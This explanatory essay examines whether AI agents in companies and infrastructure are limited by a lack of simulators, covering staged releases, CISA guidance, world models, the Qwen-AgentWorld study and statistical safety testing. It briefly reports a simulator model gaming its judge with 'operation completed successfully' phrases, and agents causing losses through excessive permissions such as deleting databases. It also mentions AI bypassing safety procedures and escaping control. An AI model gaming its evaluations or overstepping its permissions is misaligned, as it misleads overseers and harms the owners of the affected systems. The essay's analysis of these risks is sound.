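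Waiting helps only if new information arrives in the meantime. An owner who postpones the first rebuild of a database for a year learns nothing about its risks unless other people have been rebuilding theirs. A company can seek the information deliberately by running a *pilot*, a small trial of the project. In the example, it should be willing to pay up to 16 for a pilot that reveals the answer in a year. A pilot that gives the right answer 80% of the time is worth less, because following its advice gains about 25 before the cost of the pilot. At 70%, the gain is only 20, the same as from investing immediately, so the pilot would be worth nothing.

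Companies can also divide customers, shops or machines into groups at random and make the change in only some of them. Random assignment keeps the results from depending on who volunteered or which shops were already doing well. Luo and colleagues could not divide a single plant this way, so they alternated days instead. Alternating days works only if the effects of one day fade before the next, so a company could not use it to test a decision that permanently changes the plant.

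In a *staged release*, a company extends a change to more users only if the previous stage went well. For example, a company with 100,000 customers might first let an agent handle the accounts of only 1,000.

| Customers harmed by a fault | Chance that the first stage reveals it | Average number harmed in the first stage | Average number harmed if released to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 99% | 5 | 500 |
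| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0.1 | 10 |

The first stage almost always catches a common fault after it has harmed a few people, but usually misses a rare one. It also misses harm that appears only after the stage ends.

Most importantly, the harm has to stay within the group. If the agent handles 1,000 accounts but has permission to delete the database that all 100,000 customers share, the first stage puts every customer at risk. The software losses described earlier show why the company has to restrict the agent's permissions as well as its workload.

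### What official guidance asks for

*Operational technology* means computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, turbines and signals. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) gives advice on using AI in these systems. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, published it on 3 December 2025 jointly with security agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The advice is not law, so operators can ignore it unless a regulator or a contract requires them to follow it.

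The agencies ask operators to understand the technology, decide whether a task needs AI at all, set rules for testing and responsibility, and build in oversight and protection against failure.

| Safeguard | What the agencies advise |
|---|---|
| Testing | Test the system away from live equipment first, then keep checking it in use |
| Fallback | Make sure that the plant can go on running safely if the AI fails or someone switches it off |
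| Human authority | Keep people responsible for safety, and do not let language models make safety decisions |

The guidance also names two ways a system can become dangerous after passing its tests. Its model of the plant may gradually stop matching the plant, and it may bypass a safety procedure (CISA). The cooling trials ran into the first problem. Mineral deposits made the chillers less efficient over months, cleaning suddenly restored their efficiency, and temperature sensors drifted until somebody recalibrated them. A fixed policy would have become less accurate with each of these changes.

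Daily retraining deals with this, but every retraining produces a system that nobody has tested. Luo and colleagues wrote tests from expert knowledge, combined the results into a single score, and relied mainly on that score to decide whether to deploy a new model. This is reasonable for a plant with a three-step horizon and a few dozen known relationships. An operator of a larger system would need to know which relationships to test, and the dangerous ones may be those that the experts don't know about and the records don't include.

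A fallback also has to stay in working order. Operators who rarely take control can lose the skill, and a backup controller that never runs may be badly out of date in an emergency. The cooling trials happened to keep the backup tested, because the old controller ran the plant every other day and the engineers would soon have noticed if it had stopped working.

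## Does the need for learned simulators limit agents in firms and infrastructure?

The agent that ran the chilled-water plants learned on live equipment and never had a simulator, while the plasma controller practised in nothing else. Whether an agent needs a simulator therefore depends on the job. The argument that this need limits agents in firms and infrastructure has four premises:

1. An agent becomes competent only after many trials.
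2. The real system cannot supply those trials safely.
3. Only a simulator can supply them instead.
4. Nobody has good enough simulators of firms and infrastructure.

Agents cannot become competent at a job if all four are true of it, but they may be able to if even one is false. The argument can therefore hold for running a company and fail for fixing bugs.

### Why some researchers expect a limit

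Yann LeCun, who used to lead AI research at Meta, believes an agent can be reliable only if it can predict what its actions will do. He told Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that language models are completely incapable of this. He makes exceptions for coding and mathematics, where reasoning largely consists of manipulating symbols.

LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, compares two ways to build an agent. The first maps observations directly to actions, which is how he says language-model agents work. The second uses a world model to predict the results of several possible plans, and picks one that completes the task without breaking a safety limit. For the tank that overflows above 100 litres, the agent would predict that opening the valve at 95 litres could raise the level to 101, and would look for another plan. LeCun advises researchers to abandon reinforcement learning in favour of such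 planning, except when a plan's result differs from the prediction. His company, AMI Labs, is developing world models for industrial process control, among other uses.

Like V-JEPA 2, these models predict only a summary of what will happen. LeCun therefore says that a world model should not be a "digital twin", a detailed replica of a machine or plant, though his kind of world model is still a learned simulator.

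Timothy Lee, who is less hopeful, argues in Understanding AI that engineers need a lot of real data to build a faithful simulator, so simulation cannot replace the slow work of collecting it. For example, engineers who simulate a rocket have to leave out most of the physics, and they can judge what to leave out only if they know how rockets fail. Engineers who know that fuel sloshing in a tank can push the rocket off course can fix the tank, but those who don't will probably leave sloshing out of the simulator. Lee thinks that running a company or negotiating a contract is harder still to simulate, because much of the work is predicting other people.

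LeCun sees learned simulators as the remedy, while Lee sees them as the bottleneck. They disagree partly because LeCun's models can ignore unpredictable details, so they may need less data than a full replica. But Lee's objection still holds if the data contain no examples of the relevant failure. LeCun notes that an Airbus A380 has 25,000 sensors, and hopes that models can learn from such data how complex machines behave. Nearly all of those readings come from normal flights, so they contain little information about an engine that fails in an unusual way.

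*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, by Barak and Edelman, is mainly about whether AI could escape human control, but two of its claims also apply to companies. The first is about learning. If any step can lead to a dead end and the reward comes only after the last step, the chance of learning anything useful falls exponentially with the number of steps. With a 5% risk of a dead end at each step, an agent completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, but a 200-step task about once in 28,500 attempts. In a game, the agent can go back to an earlier position and try something else. Barak and Edelman point out that this is impossible in the real world.

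Barak and Edelman also claim that skill matters less the further ahead one has to plan. Advanced weather models are much better than simple ones for the next few days but hardly better for the distant future. They expect the same in business, so they think an AI engineer would be much more useful than an AI chief executive. As evidence, they cite test scores from the Swedish army. Men who went on to run companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for future doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about AI, because the scores cover only the human range and boards also choose executives for other qualities. Human executives cannot predict an unpredictable future either, so the claim is a reason to expect that an agent would do little better than they do, but not that it would do worse.

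Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a delay rather than a permanent limit. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AlphaZero, which mastered its games in hours, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades. Both improved by repeatedly acting and learning from the results, but developers could expand the cars' driving only as fast as safety allowed. They add that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so agents may have to learn it separately in each company.

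They also describe a case in which records were misleading. The software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could rely on diagnoses doctors had already made.

### How many trials does competence take?

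Agents now start with knowledge from their training text, some of which describes mistakes they would otherwise have to make for themselves. Barak and Edelman estimated that a worker reads about two million tokens (word fragments) a year, and they expected future models to train on a trillion, which would take the worker half a million years to read. More recently, the best models have needed about as few moves as people to work out the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. The cooling agent had no such background knowledge, but it needed only about 13,000 decisions because its horizon was so short.

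An agent cannot know from pretraining whether a particular company has a backup, but it can find out by looking at the storage account or asking an administrator. It can learn many other local facts the same way, without risking anything.

The agent cannot look up the probability of a rare accident in this way. Somebody has to run the trials, as with the risky rebuild. Tasks that require fine control, such as holding a plasma in shape, also take a lot of practice. Competence therefore requires many trials in some tasks, but not in all.

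### Can agents practise on the real system?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that agents should learn mainly from the real world, because human-written data are running out as a source of improvement and cannot take an agent beyond what people already know. One of their examples is AlphaProof, which learned from about 100,000 formal proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. Such a program is ideal for practice because a wrong proof does no harm.

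Silver and Sutton want agents to learn continuously for years, using rewards such as profit, energy use or exam results. Each agent would have a world model and correct it whenever a prediction failed. Kahn (2026) reported in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* that Silver has since left DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence. According to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup*, the company aims to build a superintelligence that never stops learning.

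Silver and Sutton's plan for safety relies on trial and error. If an agent pursues the wrong goal, they suggest, people can notice the early signs and correct its reward before serious harm occurs, such as a paperclip factory using up the Earth's resources. This can work if the early mistakes are small, but the correction comes too late if the first sign of trouble is the loss of a company's only database. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that learning from physical experience takes time. A new drug still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, and they suggest that such delays may slow how fast AI improves itself.

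*The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) objects that nobody knows how to ensure that such agents pursue the goals their designers intend. For agents in companies, rustj's *The Shape of the Ask* raises the more immediate objection that their results depend on other people's decisions. A purchasing agent's profit depends on what suppliers decide, and suppliers may change their behaviour once they know how the agent works.

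Sutton draws the opposite conclusion from the same difficulty and argues that agents should keep learning after deployment. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, he says that nobody can generate artificial data about other people's thoughts, and that any simulation is microscopic compared with the world. His co-founder Khurram Javed agrees that simulators are useful, but wants agents to build their own. When engineers build a simulator for self-driving cars, they have to find and fix its errors themselves, while an agent with its own model could correct it from experience. This would save a lot of human work, but the agent would still have to experience a failure, or something like it, before adding that failure to its model.

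Agents could share this experience. Suppose an accident happens once in 10,000 jobs, and each company gives its agent ten jobs a day.

| | One company | 1,000 companies sharing data |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per day | 10 | 10,000 |
| Average wait for the first accident | 1,000 days | 1 day |

If the companies report their accidents and the developer can correct the fault, most of the companies will never have an accident. But at least one company has to have the first accident, and a shared fault can affect many companies at once. If a software update makes a routine command dangerous, all 1,000 agents may run it on the same morning.

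The coding tool Cursor already pools experience in this way. Javed says that its developers collect data from many users of its autocomplete feature and then update the model in batches. These trials are unusually safe because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. Javed objects that a company cannot teach the shared model something specific to its own work. Updating a model on one user's data alone can damage what it has already learned, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Sutton thinks the problem is curable, but the method he and Javed propose would require training a new model from scratch. Privacy is another obstacle, since Narayanan and Kapoor expect many companies to be reluctant to share their data.

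Agents can therefore get plenty of trials in real systems when each mistake does little harm, or when a person sees the agent's suggestion before anyone acts on it. But they cannot safely collect many examples of rare and severe accidents there, even if they share their data.

### Are there good enough simulators?

Engineers usually don't need a learned simulator for software, because a sandbox runs the actual program. Mentors, records and safety limits can also reduce the number of dangerous trials. A simulator is therefore not the only substitute for practice on the real system, although all of these methods have gaps.

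A company might still want a simulator for a system it cannot copy. WebDreamer and DreamGym showed that language models could serve as simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) explains that further training on recorded interactions can improve the models' predictions.

The most extensive test so far is *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen team. The team trained two language models on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict what an agent would see after each action. The recordings covered seven settings, including the command line, web search and Android phones. The team tested various models on 2,170 interactions from real runs. Another language model compared each prediction with what had happened and rated it on five qualities, including accuracy and consistency.

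The larger Qwen model scored 58.7 out of 100 on average, slightly ahead of the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 at 58.3. It scored 68.5 on software engineering but only 37.8 on web search, where the right answer depends on what is currently online. Of the five qualities rated, factual accuracy was the weakest. The scores are ratings, not percentages of correct predictions, but they do show that LeCun's "completely incapable" is too strong, at least for computer systems. The Qwen team also cite a proof by Richens and colleagues that any agent able to handle a wide enough range of tasks must have learned a world model. If so, capable language-model agents already have one, and its accuracy is what matters.

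A learned simulator may not be accurate enough for irreversible actions. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) points out that deleting a file can change a system without producing any informative output. A simulator could correctly predict a blank line on the screen and still fail to record that the file is gone. The Qwen team's scoring also accepts plausible guesses about anything that existed before the agent started, such as the contents of a file, because the simulator has no access to the real ones. This is reasonable for a general test, but a plausible guess does not help a company that needs to know whether its own backup exists.

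During training, the Qwen model also learned to raise its scores without improving its predictions, by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully", which the judging model rated highly. The team corrected this by checking some predictions with ordinary code and improving the judge's instructions. An agent that practised in the uncorrected simulator might have learned that its commands nearly always work.

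Even so, an imperfect simulator can be useful for training. The Qwen team report that agents trained in their simulator improved more than agents trained only in real environments. One reason is that the team could create awkward situations on demand, such as a disk that fills up halfway through an installation. A company could simulate a failed backup in the same way, but only if someone thought to include it.

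*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a way to correct a learned simulator with only a few real trials. One language model proposes experiments and another predicts their results from past records. The researchers then run a few of the proposals with the best predictions and add the results to the records. This check is efficient because those proposals are also the ones the simulator is most likely to have overrated. But it requires trying the actions for real, which is acceptable for a computer experiment but not for a command that might destroy a company's data.

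Good simulators are therefore available for most software and, to some extent, for machines with physics that engineers understand. They are still unavailable for the behaviour of suppliers, customers and competitors.

### Learning a task and proving it safe

An agent may learn a task in ten trials, but its owner may need thousands to find out how often it fails. Suppose the agent fails with probability p on each job, independently of the others. The chance that it completes n jobs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the owner needs enough jobs for this chance to fall to 5%:

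(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 / p

This is known as the *rule of three*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

| Failure rate to rule out | Jobs without a failure | Time at 50 jobs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 20 months |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 164 years |

The rule applies however the agent learned, so better prior knowledge does not reduce these numbers. A safe agent can also fail the test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of the owner's limit, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 jobs.

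The jobs must also be independent and resemble the agent's future work. Running one test 30,000 times on copies of the same database reveals little about other databases. In a learned simulator, 30,000 successes show only that the agent is safe in the simulator. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever the owner retrains the agent.

The owner can reduce the number of trials by testing the agent and a separate check on its work individually. Suppose the agent makes a dangerous mistake in at most one job in 100, and the check misses at most one such mistake in 100. If their failures are independent, a dangerous mistake gets through at most once in 10,000 jobs. The owner can establish both figures, with a combined confidence of at least 90%, by giving the agent about 300 jobs and the check about 300 planted mistakes. This takes about 600 trials instead of 30,000. But the calculation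 does not hold if the agent and the check share the same weaknesses, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did.

Engineers can assess some risks with hardly any trials. For example, an engineer can inspect an agent's permissions to confirm that it isn't allowed to delete a database. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving a system only the access it needs. They also recommend fail-safes, which put a system into a safe state when something goes wrong, and circuit breakers, which stop it when it crosses a set limit. Both limit the harm from an agent even when nobody knows its failure rate.

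It is reasonable to ask for more evidence about an agent than about a new employee, who doesn't have to complete 30,000 trials without a mistake. Thousands of copies of an agent can share the same blind spot, whereas an employee's blind spots affect only that person's work. Even so, an agent that fails less often than the people it replaces could be an improvement.

### Four jobs compared

The ratings below are judgements, based on how the premises apply to each job.

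| | Software maintenance | Purchasing | Grid operation | Company strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much engineers can copy | Most of it | The software, but not the suppliers | The physics, but not every fault | Very little |
| Delay of feedback | Minutes, sometimes months | Days to months | Seconds, or years for wear | Years |
| Dependence on other people | Low to medium | High | Medium | Very high |
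| Worst error | Lost or leaked data | A ruinous contract | A widespread blackout | The company fails |
| Limit from lack of simulators | Weak | Moderate | Moderate | Strong, but for people too |

In *software maintenance*, agents can practise on copies of the real programs, and tests usually reveal a mistake within minutes. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks but have been improving on them about as quickly as on clean ones. The worst incidents so far involved excessive permissions, which a company can fix without a simulator. Companies could check this rating by counting serious mistakes per 10,000 live jobs by agents with restricted permissions and tested backups. The rating would be too optimistic if such agents did well on copies but still caused serious losses on live systems, or if agents' changes passed every test but made the software harder to maintain years later.

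In *purchasing*, engineers can copy the ordering system but not the suppliers. Narayanan and Kapoor note that tasks such as booking travel are much less risky than driving, but that mistakes are still costly enough to make learning from real experience difficult. A spending limit can make this learning affordable. If an agent may spend up to £200 per order and wastes all the money on 5% of its first 1,000 orders, the company loses at most £10,000. With a limit of £200,000, the same mistakes could cost £10 million. The agent could therefore learn by trial and error to make small purchases such as stationery, but not large ones such as factories.

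The limit on purchasing would look weaker if agents made a profit for a full year without staff correcting their orders, or if simulated suppliers accurately predicted prices and delays in later deals. It would look stronger if suppliers learned to exploit agents faster than the agents learned to resist.

For *grid operation*, engineers already have good physics-based simulators, so an agent can practise without a learned one. Proving that the agent is safe is harder than training it. An agent that decides every five minutes makes about 105,000 decisions a year, but almost all of them are made when the grid is stable. If the grid has 20 serious emergencies a year, observing 30,000 of them would take 1,500 years. Engineers can simulate emergencies much faster, but only the kinds they think of.

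A grid operator could run the agent as an adviser for several years and compare its advice with what the staff did. The operator could also give the simulator the data from just before each real disturbance and check whether it reproduces what followed. If the simulator did so reliably, even for new kinds of disturbance, the operator would have a good case for giving the agent more control. If disturbances kept arising from causes that the simulator left out, the agent should remain an adviser.

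In *company strategy*, all four premises hold for an agent that learns by trial and error. A company cannot practise a merger, and the results take years to appear and depend on competitors, customers and governments. But human executives cannot practise either. Someone who makes four major decisions a year makes only 80 in 20 years, and can seldom tell what would have happened otherwise. Executives rely mostly on knowledge from other sources, which language models also have. The lack of a simulator therefore limits how good an agent can become, but does not by itself make it worse than a person. An agent could also learn from the smaller decisions within a strategy, for example by testing a new price in randomly chosen shops.

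Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections. If AI systems clearly beat teams of experienced forecasters on questions several years ahead, that would be evidence against both this prediction and Barak and Edelman's claim that skill matters less over long horizons. A more direct test would be to randomly assign a few hundred similar small businesses to agents or human managers and compare their profits and failures after five years. Andon Labs' shop and café cannot provide this evidence, because luck could explain the success or failure of any one business.
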